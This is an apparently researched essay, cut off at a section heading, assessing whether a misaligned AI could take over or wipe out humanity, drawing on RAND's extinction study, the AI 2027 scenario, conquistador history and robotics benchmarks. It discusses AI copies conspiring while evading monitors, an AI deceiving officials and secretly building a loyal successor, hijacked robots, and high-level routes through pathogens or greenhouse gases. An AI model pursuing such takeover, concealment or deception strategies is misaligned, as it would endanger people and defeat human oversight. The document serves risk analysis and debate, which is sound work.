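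The 200,000 copies were answering separate customers, not working on a shared plan. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that such fleets don't all work in harmony, although companies do use groups of agents when they want the best performance. To become a power in their own right, the copies would have to work together well and side with one another against people.

Large groups have trouble sharing some kinds of work. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated AI researchers might make limited progress, because somebody has to divide up the work, coordinate it and put the results together. A standard formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how severe this limit can be. If a fraction $s$ of a project has to happen one step at a time, and the rest can be shared among $N$ workers, the group finishes the project faster than a single worker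 by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, 100 copies of an AI finish it about 17 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies finish it only about 20 times as fast.

This limit matters much less when nobody has to combine the results. A million copies could each run a different scam or look for flaws in a different program. Having many copies would therefore help an AI more with theft and hacking than with inventing a weapon, unless the copies found better ways to share research than people have.

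Copies of the same model may not be loyal to each other, even though they are so alike, because the same model can evidently behave very differently from one run to the next. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, for example, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in only some of its runs.

A conspiracy among a million copies of an AI would be hard to keep secret. As with human helpers, a tiny chance that any one copy reports the plan can become a large chance that at least one does. The AI could reduce this risk by telling only a few copies, but the others would then be working for their owners as usual, and it would have to win them over later, perhaps at the moment of the attack. The company could also read the messages between copies. METR found in early 2026 that agents were significantly weaker at stealth than at writing software.

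In the same exercises, one agent shared its accounts with later ones without being told to, which is also some evidence for cooperation. But the agents were all looking for the same kind of hidden data, and the first agent lost nothing by sharing. A test in which copies have conflicting tasks would be more informative, for example one where two companies use the same model to negotiate against each other.

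### Rivals only slightly behind

Several companies and governments will have powerful AIs, and each could use its own to resist the others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any level of AI would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for world domination, over rivals only one level behind. People who favour a race between countries tend to assume that some level would. For example, a country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI.

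They also give reasons to expect that leads will stay small. Followers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model. Powerful states can steal the leader's model, because AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of cybersecurity, and only the fifth is enough to stop a determined, well-resourced state. A country that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Military strength depends partly on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build even if an AI designs them quickly.

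*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the opposing view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to automate AI research, so that the leader keeps improving faster than everyone else. Even a lead that stays the same in months is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. A three-month lead makes the leader's AI about 19% better than its rival's on some measure of ability if that measure doubles every year, and eight times as good if it doubles every month.

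Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it harder for the leading country to keep control of its AI, and a country that had lost control of its AI wouldn't have a decisive advantage. This gives governments a good argument against racing, but it shouldn't reassure people who worry about the AI itself, since the AI may gain the power that the government lost.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between rival AIs protects people only if the AIs stay loyal to their owners. If AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, he says, we should compare the total number and resources of AIs with those of humans, and the rivalry between companies doesn't help. The ease of stealing models makes this worse, because a country that caught up by stealing its rival's AI would be defending itself with copies of the same AI, along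 with any hidden aims it had.

But AIs from different companies might have little reason to side with one another. They may want quite different things, so an AI could have as much to fear from a victorious rival as from people. Sotala expects such rivalry to make AIs attack early. To cooperate, the AIs would have to agree on how to divide what they won, with no court to enforce the deal. Cold Takes explicitly assumes that AIs coordinate and says little about how, except that they could email each other. The balance-of-power objection is therefore weak when one AI is widely copied and stronger when there are many different AIs.

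A balance also requires the rivals to have similar numbers of AIs. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the two countries had equally good AIs that each used the same amount of computing power, the American ones could outnumber the Chinese ones by about seven to one. A country whose AIs were only slightly less able could therefore still have far fewer of them.

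### Small forces that conquered large societies

History provides some evidence about whether a small group with modest advantages can overcome a much larger society. In 2020, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo examined three conquests by Spanish and Portuguese commanders in the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000 people. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses, but he returned in 1521 and captured it.

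Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor in an ambush. He gave orders through his prisoner and later ruled through a puppet. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, helped Portugal seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place at first, and is also fighting its own side. He thinks the conquistadors had better technology and more diplomatic cunning than their enemies, but not enormously so. He argues that equipment wasn't enough, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. In *Lessons on AI Takeover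 from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as getting people to obey you. A commander can start with a small force because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

Cortés relied heavily on native allies. In the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so at most about one fighter in 80 was Spanish. The Tlaxcalans and others joined him because they hated Aztec rule, and they had good reason to think they were using him. Spain later broke its treaties with them and took control of the whole region. A comparable AI takeover would be a war between people in which one side took advice from an AI and realized too late that the AI was in charge. Cortés's dependence on allies fits Karnofsky's argument well, but it also makes the conquest poor evidence of what 500 men could do against a united society.

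Disease makes the American cases harder to interpret. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico, Kokotajlo says, smallpox struck only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage, lost him and fled the capital, and it killed Cortés's native allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo therefore thinks disease mattered mainly because it caused chaos. That is plausible for the fall of Tenochtitlán but less convincing for what followed, because the Spaniards were much less vulnerable to smallpox than their allies were, which may have helped them betray those allies and stay in power.

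Afonso's success didn't depend on disease or civil war, but he wanted ports rather than whole empires. He had better ships, and he received more support from home than the other two. They conquered entire empires, but in societies that were also suffering from epidemics.

The conquests also took longer than the dramatic episodes suggest. The Spanish didn't fully control the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and one Inca rebellion wiped out four columns of reinforcements. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk notes that in Mexico the Spanish at first left most local rulers in place and used the existing systems of tribute and labour. Capturing a society's ruler can bring a great deal of power quickly, but only if the people underneath keep following orders.

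Other small groups have taken power in ways that look more like Karnofsky's scenario. The British East India Company, founded in 1600, first earned money from trade, then acquired fortified posts, then hired Indian soldiers and eventually ruled much of India. This took more than a century, and the company had a royal charter. In 1917 the Bolsheviks seized Petrograd's telephone exchange, bridges and railway stations within days, but three years of war and an earlier revolution had already badly weakened the country.

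All of these stories are about winners, whom people remember much better than losers. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. He chose Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a third case from around the same time, and then found Afonso. This is a better test than just listing famous conquerors, but it still favors successes because he was looking for successful conquests.

When someone at his talk asked about expeditions that failed, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, often of starvation. If we add Cortés and Pizarro, about 14% to 25% of the expeditions in this rough count succeeded. But most of the failed expeditions never found an empire to attack, so we can learn little from them about the chance of defeating one. To estimate that chance, we would need a list of small forces that attacked large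 societies and lost, and many of those would have left hardly any record.

A low success rate would be only partly reassuring in the case of AI, because if a single success would be permanent, defenders would have to stop every attempt. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95%. The real chance should be lower, because people would probably learn from early failures and make later attempts harder, as they do with computer security.

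The conquistadors also came from across an ocean, so the Aztecs couldn't inspect or disable Cortés's forces before he landed. An initially ordinary agent would lack that advantage. Even with it, Cortés nearly lost everything when he fled Tenochtitlán, and he recovered because Tlaxcala, a city with its own army, took him in. An AI that lost its servers at a similar moment would need an ally with data centres and a reason to risk sheltering it.

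## Which physical systems it would have to control

An AI that had gathered money, allies and copies of itself would still have to act physically to kill everyone or bring down civilisation. Under the total-control requirement, it would have to control every device. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has examined in some detail what an AI would need instead.

### RAND's study of extinction

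In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND's Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. Vermeer (2025) explained the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it.

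"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, analyses how an AI might exploit three dangers often called existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change). It considers only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. It defines success as the death of the whole species, which excludes a global catastrophe or the collapse of society that leaves survivors.

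Nuclear weapons didn't meet this standard. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, the team thinks the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit them all, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

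The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. They judged that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them in some other way.

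Simple arithmetic shows why isolation matters so much. If a disease reaches a fraction $a$ of a population $N$ and kills a fraction $m$ of the people it reaches, the number of survivors is

$$N\,(1 - a\,m).$$

A disease that infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them would leave 820,000 survivors, and one that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million.

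Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and the team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. This scenario comes closest to refuting the team's hypothesis, because no community can isolate itself from the atmosphere. The AI would have to organise production on that scale while evading international monitoring. People make a greater mass of plastic each year, but that takes an enormous industry, which doesn't have to be hidden.

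The team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that an AI with access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions could still cause considerable devastation. Across the three cases, the team found four things an AI would need:

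- *An objective.* It would have to aim at human extinction.
- *Key physical systems.* It would have to control the systems that create the threat, such as those for launching nuclear weapons or manufacturing chemicals.
- *Persuasion and concealment.* It would have to get people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
- *Operation without people.* It would have to carry on once society began to collapse, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

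An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, according to the team. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

### A few systems and a high bar

To meet the second requirement, a superintelligence wouldn't have to control most devices. If it used chemical plants, for example, it wouldn't need missiles, and it could ignore nearly all of the world's phones, cars and tractors.

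How many systems an AI would need to control depends largely on whether the harm spreads by itself. Gases mix through the whole atmosphere and diseases pass from person to person, so control of a few sites could affect people everywhere, whereas a robot can only hurt people it can reach. The last stage of extinction would therefore be very demanding. To kill people who had isolated themselves from a disease, an AI would need physical reach into thousands of remote places, which is closer to total control than anything it would need at the start.

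An AI might not have to control even the key systems directly. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk* considers three ways an AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that the RAND team thought two of them were serious risks. The AI could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, or it could deceive the people authorised to use the weapons. The deceived officials would keep full control of their weapons and use them for what they thought were their own reasons.

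The high bar also limits what we can conclude from the verdict on nuclear weapons, because the team deliberately left out irreversible collapse, which is also an existential outcome. If one person in 10,000 survived a catastrophe, a city of a million would have 100 people left, and a small town might have one. Those survivors might find one another and keep the species going, but they might never rebuild a power grid or a hospital. Evidence that some people would survive is therefore a good reason to doubt extinction, but a poor reason to think civilisation would recover.

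The Observatory mainly objects that an AI could take control by killing far fewer people. It says the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population. Once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction by any means, however slow.

People usually surrender long before they are all dead, but the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when a large German army was already deep inside the country and could occupy it. The 0.01% figure leaves out that army. The occupation also ended after five years because Germany's enemies kept fighting elsewhere. Disempowerment requires much less killing than extinction, but an AI that wanted a permanent surrender would still need something to do the work of an occupying army, and no undefeated enemies abroad.

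The Observatory also complains that the RAND team looked at only three routes, when a superintelligence might find others. This is logically correct, because the hypothesis was that *no* scenario exists, and any number of failed scenarios couldn't prove that, though one successful scenario would refute it. But a reader of the Observatory's reply asked for a concrete example of another strategy, which I think was fair. An unknown route may exist, so we shouldn't treat the study as proof of safety, but we can't infer from that possibility what the route would require.

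### How exposed the systems are

Robots would let an AI act physically without human helpers. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, other RAND researchers (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) count self-driving cars, drones, and machines in homes and businesses as robots. Millions are already in use. The researchers warn that these robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, such as a hostile state or a rogue AI agent, because many could share the same vulnerability.

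In the worst cases Vermeer and colleagues consider, a state or a misaligned AI uses hijacked robots for a coordinated attack on infrastructure. An attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, for instance, could endanger a million people who live or work nearby and disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. There might be too few people to make repairs if robots had taken over much of that work. This would be terrible, but it would endanger only about one in 8,000 people worldwide. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts. They think existing good security practice could reduce the danger if companies actually followed it, and they recommend designing robots for specialised jobs and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities.

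Shared vulnerabilities make it easy to see why an AI might control a great many devices without coming anywhere near all of them. Suppose the world has ten million robots, divided equally among 20 designs with unrelated software, and an AI has a 20% chance of finding a way to control each design. The chance that it controls at least one design, and so half a million robots, is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%.$$

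On average, the AI would control four designs, or two million robots. The chance that it controls all 20 designs is $0.2^{20}$, or about one in a hundred trillion. If all the robots used the same software, the AI would have a 20% chance of controlling all of them and an 80% chance of controlling none. Using different software therefore makes some loss of control more likely but a complete loss almost impossible.

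*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise exploring how a government might respond. Each run had different participants, who played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first heard about a massive cyberattack whose source the government was struggling to identify. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The agents controlled robots, drones and some of the systems that run water and power supplies.

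Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the government's current capabilities were inadequate, and some said an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents had already spread as far as the scenario supposed. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI models, secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. They didn't think the United States had such a plan. They also noted that most of the relevant experts work for private companies, and that the government would have to rely on the owners of the affected networks for information.

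The scenario assumed that an AI had taken over those systems, so the exercise provides no evidence that one could. It is better evidence of how unprepared people would be after such a takeover. If officials blamed China for an AI's attack, they might use the systems they still controlled against China instead of the AI.

### The takeover in *AI 2027*

The RAND team started with extinction and worked out what it would require. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with the AI of early 2025 and moves forward one period at a time to two alternative endings. In the darker one, an American company and the US government decide not to slow down because they fear losing a race with China.

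In one ending of *AI 2027*, a company's AI has secretly built a successor by late 2027, called Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to people. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials because it is extremely good at ordinary lobbying and office politics. It could perhaps attempt a coup at this point, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. It has no robot army yet, and its influence comes from giving advice that hardly anyone wants to do without. *AI 2027* nevertheless says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

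In the AI 2027 scenario, America and China set up special economic zones in 2028. Their AIs plan new factories there, and the governments waive most regulations. Investors supply trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to build the factories, following detailed instructions through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but is actually a compromise between the two AIs and now has no rival.

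Consensus-1 waits longer than a human plotter would, because each month makes it more certain to win. By early 2030, its factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030, it releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

This AI meets all of RAND's requirements without breaking into physical systems to seize them. People build most of these systems for it, openly and at great expense, because they expect to benefit.

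### Kaveh's objection

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, thinks stories like this one explain the wrong part. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he says they spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI might come to have bad goals, then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. He accepts that machines could become better than the best humans, but doubts that this would let them cause extinction within the foreseeable future.

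Kaveh says that some writers on AI safety treat the physical world like a chessboard, where you can be sure that a much stronger opponent will beat you without knowing which moves they will use. But intelligence can't move material around the world instantly, and hauling enough of it to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He also thinks it would be logistically impossible to prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

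In chess, the stronger player wins reliably only because both sides start with the same pieces. A decent amateur would beat the best chess program if the program had only a king and a few pawns. An initially ordinary agent starts with the equivalent of hardly any pieces, so the comparison with chess supports pessimism only if we can explain how the agent gets more.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They still described specific steps that we can check, because they thought that merely claiming a clever AI would find some way to win would waste much of the project's value.

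In *AI 2027*, the robot economy starts by converting existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War, but about five times as fast. It buys what it lacks from the human economy and depends on human mines until its AIs have found new deposits and better ways to exploit them. In its footnotes, *AI 2027* also estimates how fast factories could reproduce. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, weighing roughly 1.5 million tonnes in total, while the building probably weighs well under a million tonnes. A factory can therefore produce its own weight in machines in less than a year.

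This calculation leaves out most of the supply chain. The factory makes cars from steel, batteries and computer chips made elsewhere, and a self-reproducing economy would also have to reproduce the plants that make them. If we scale up from the weight and floor area of the Empire State Building, as the footnote suggests, the Shanghai factory weighs about 600,000 tonnes and would take about five months to produce its own weight in cars. If the mills, mines and other plants that supply it weighed nine times as much as the factory, the whole system would take about four years.

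The scenario's own growth rates also make its final year hard to believe. *AI 2027* suggests that an autonomous robot economy would double in size in about a year, and somewhat faster while it could still trade with people. If production started at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, it would reach about 2.8 million a month by the middle of 2030. If it doubled every six months, it would reach 8 million a month, roughly the rate at which the world now makes cars and trucks. Robots are only part of what these factories would produce, but an economy on this scale wouldn't fill large parts of the ocean. To do that, it would have to double every few weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that some plants and insects reproduce that quickly, but no industry has ever grown that fast.

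Kaveh's point about materials seems to succeed against the date of 2030, but less so against "probably ever". AI 2027 presented 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, and its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. More importantly, slow construction would delay an AI without stopping it. The scenario's Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, and an AI like that could wait 20 years for its factories if people kept building them. The delay would mainly help people by giving them more time to find out what the AI was planning.

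Kaveh's point about detection depends on what the AI has to hide. In *AI 2027*, it can build factories, robots and drones openly because both governments want them. It only has to hide its intentions and the weapons it uses at the end. That is much less to conceal than a secret machine civilisation, but hiding the weapons is still difficult. Many people would have to miss the preparations for an attack on every major population at once, unless the AI was also in charge of detecting such preparations.

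The objection is strongest on logistics. *AI 2027* covers the survivors in half a sentence, in which drones find people in bunkers and on submarines. RAND identified such isolated people as the key limitation of the pathogen route. The AI would have to complete a huge search to find them all before they recovered enough to fight back. But this difficulty casts doubt only on extinction. In the story, people lose control before the factories exist, so even if every weapon failed, the AI would still be running the economy and advising the governments.

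### Defenders with advanced technology

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (vitalik.eth, 2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it is set in a world that has cured most diseases. He says that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in our buildings.

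He estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, early warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of $4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would spread slowly, if at all. These are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when the others are in place. An attacker could also design a disease to get around the defences. But even partial protection could leave many more survivors, and constant monitoring for unknown viruses would make it harder to spread one unnoticed.

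He is also optimistic about computer security, which matters for every system an AI might hijack. An attacker with a superhuman tool for finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if no one else had one. But if everyone had such tools, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software, and the systems that keep people alive could become very hard to break into. The dangerous period is before defenders catch up, as the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face suggests.

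vitalik.eth gives three conditions for these defences to work. Physical security has to be in the hands of local authorities that aren't all puppets of the leading AI. The AI must be unable to disable everybody's defences at once by hacking. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. *AI 2027* violates the first and third conditions well before the attack, since the AI has captured governments and the media by then, and the second-strongest AI has already made a deal with the strongest. His objection therefore works best in a world where several AIs remain in different hands and some of them stay loyal.

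Defences that only partly work could still deter an AI with a lot to lose. Suppose Consensus-1 can get 95% of what it wants without violence, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. By the earlier calculation about timing, it should attack only if it is more than 95% sure of success, and a few million survivors with working weapons might be enough to deter it. But this deterrent is strong only because people have already given the AI nearly everything it wants, and it might save their lives without putting them back in control.

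## Whether it could keep running without people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because its computers need electricity and spare parts, which people supply. In *AI 2027*, the AI already has robots that can run its mines, power stations and factories by the time it kills most of humanity. According to RAND's team, an AI would have to operate without people for long enough to kill the last survivors. To continue after that, it would have to keep its computers running indefinitely.

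Richards and colleagues also included full automation of the economy that supports AI among their conditions for human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who studies whether AI could take over the world, largely accepts that requirement. She differs from such sceptics mainly in expecting AI to meet it soon.

### What self-sufficiency would take

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Whether an AI population meets this definition depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI that knew how to maintain a power station wouldn't qualify if it had no robots to do the work, though Cotra allows that it might find a creative workaround.

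To keep running, the AI would need robots to maintain and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient and fit more copies of itself onto the same chips. After that, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new buildings and power stations. In the long run, it would also have to find new materials as old ones ran out, cope with pollution from its own industry, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

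An AI could survive for a long time without growing, and it wouldn't need the whole supply chain to work as soon as people died. Suppose a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year, and it needs a tenth of the original number to run the robots that are rebuilding everything. It would then have about 22 years to get chip production going. It would have much less time to secure electricity, since a power grid could fail within days if nobody delivered fuel or repaired faults. An AI with its own solar panels, a warehouse of spare parts and some capable robots might have years to work out the rest, but its survival would depend on succeeding.

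In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages of automation by asking what would happen to an industry if people stopped working in it. At *adequacy*, the machines can barely keep the industry running by themselves, so output falls drastically but not to zero. At *parity*, losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise without people, because people only get in the way. Farming hasn't reached even the first stage, because tractors do an enormous amount of work but would all stop without farmers.

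An industry at parity could still depend heavily on people. For example, losing them might cut output by 60%, while losing the machines would cut it by 90%. Adequacy might not be enough for survival either. Suppose chip factories make enough chips each year to replace half of those in use, and a tenth of the chips in use wear out each year. If losing people cut production by 80%, the factories could still replace every chip that failed. If it cut production by 95%, the factories would still be adequate in Cotra's sense, but the AI would slowly run out of chips.

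Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, with parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Automating the production of chips and power would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in charge of them.

### How soon it could happen

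Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate for the magazine Asterisk.

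Lee relies largely on experience with earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots from the company Starship, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects it will be years before they replace most taxis with drivers.

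Past forecasts support his caution. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions about household and general-purpose robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. A ten-year forecast in robotics therefore deserves suspicion. But Cotra assumes that AI will be doing much of the engineering, which none of those forecasters could assume.

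### Hands, motors and numbers

Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects this is mostly because the AI controlling them is bad. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Gripping things this way is harder for a robot than dancing.

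A robotics challenge has weakened the argument about touch. Its creator told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras and many demonstrations by human operators. The robots were still far less skilled than people. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the robot using the key was about five times slower than a person and hadn't shown that it could open any other lock. Success across the company's challenge tasks averaged around 52%.

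Lee's stronger objection is about durability. A human body can work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Let $b$ be the number of robots that one robot's full-time work could produce in a year, including the work of mining the metal and making the parts, and let $L$ be the number of years a robot lasts. To keep their numbers constant, the robots must spend a fraction

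$$\frac{1}{bL}$$

of their working time on replacing themselves. If $b$ is 1 and a robot lasts ten years, that is 10%, which leaves most of their time for power stations and chip factories. If a robot lasts one year, it is all of their time. Robots that lasted only a week would each have to produce a replacement within the week, with nothing left over for the computers. Lee accepts that an AI could manage with fragile robots if it needed only a thousand of them, but he thinks it would need far more.

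Cotra asked whether to simply extrapolate if robot production doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, the total would reach about 10 million after ten years and 100 million in the fourteenth, if none wore out. Her forecast is therefore arithmetically possible if today's robots count as the start of the trend and an AI needs millions of them. Lee has 100 million to a billion in mind, and he thinks the count can't start until somebody builds a robot with the abilities of a human body. He expects the expansion to take another 10 to 20 years after that.

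### Robot performance in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets from bins and put them in the right containers, with a 96% success rate. The trial was a proof of concept, and DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they worked or how fast the line ran, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

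A 4% failure rate matters little if a person can pick up a dropped bracket, but a robot working alone on a long job would have to notice and correct its own errors. If it succeeded at each step 96% of the time, it would get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

DeepMind's results for other tasks vary widely. In the table, the new model's figures come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026), a Chinese technology report, and its predecessor's figures come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

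| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% (earlier model: 29%) |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% (earlier model: 0%) |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |

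The light bulb results suggest that an AI could have trouble maintaining its own hardware, since a repair usually involves installing a new part as well as removing the old one.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine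 and left it there.

The simulated robot never wears out, so the test doesn't address Lee's main worry. Real workplaces also seem harder. The Chinese news site Sina Technology reported in *具身操控双双封0* (2026) that Astra and Fable both scored zero for physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a set of ten workplace scenes that includes making milk tea and coffee.

However, progress has been very fast. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robots, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems designed specifically for robots. Robot bodies are unlikely to have improved that much in three months, so most of the gain probably came from better control. This is good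 evidence for Cotra's view that robots were held back by a lack of intelligence.

Robots can partly make up for their slowness by working longer hours. Rivière and Denain found in February that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. At a fifth of human speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would do half as much as a person on an eight-hour shift. They identify *transfer*, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining, as the main bottleneck. Warehouses need less of it because their owners can arrange everything around the robots. An AI that had lost its human staff couldn't rely on that, because it would face breakdowns that nobody had prepared a robot for. Robots also still often misunderstand their surroundings. In scenarios that Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed to expose failures, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 had a simulated robot bring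 a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

### Knowledge and profit in chip factories

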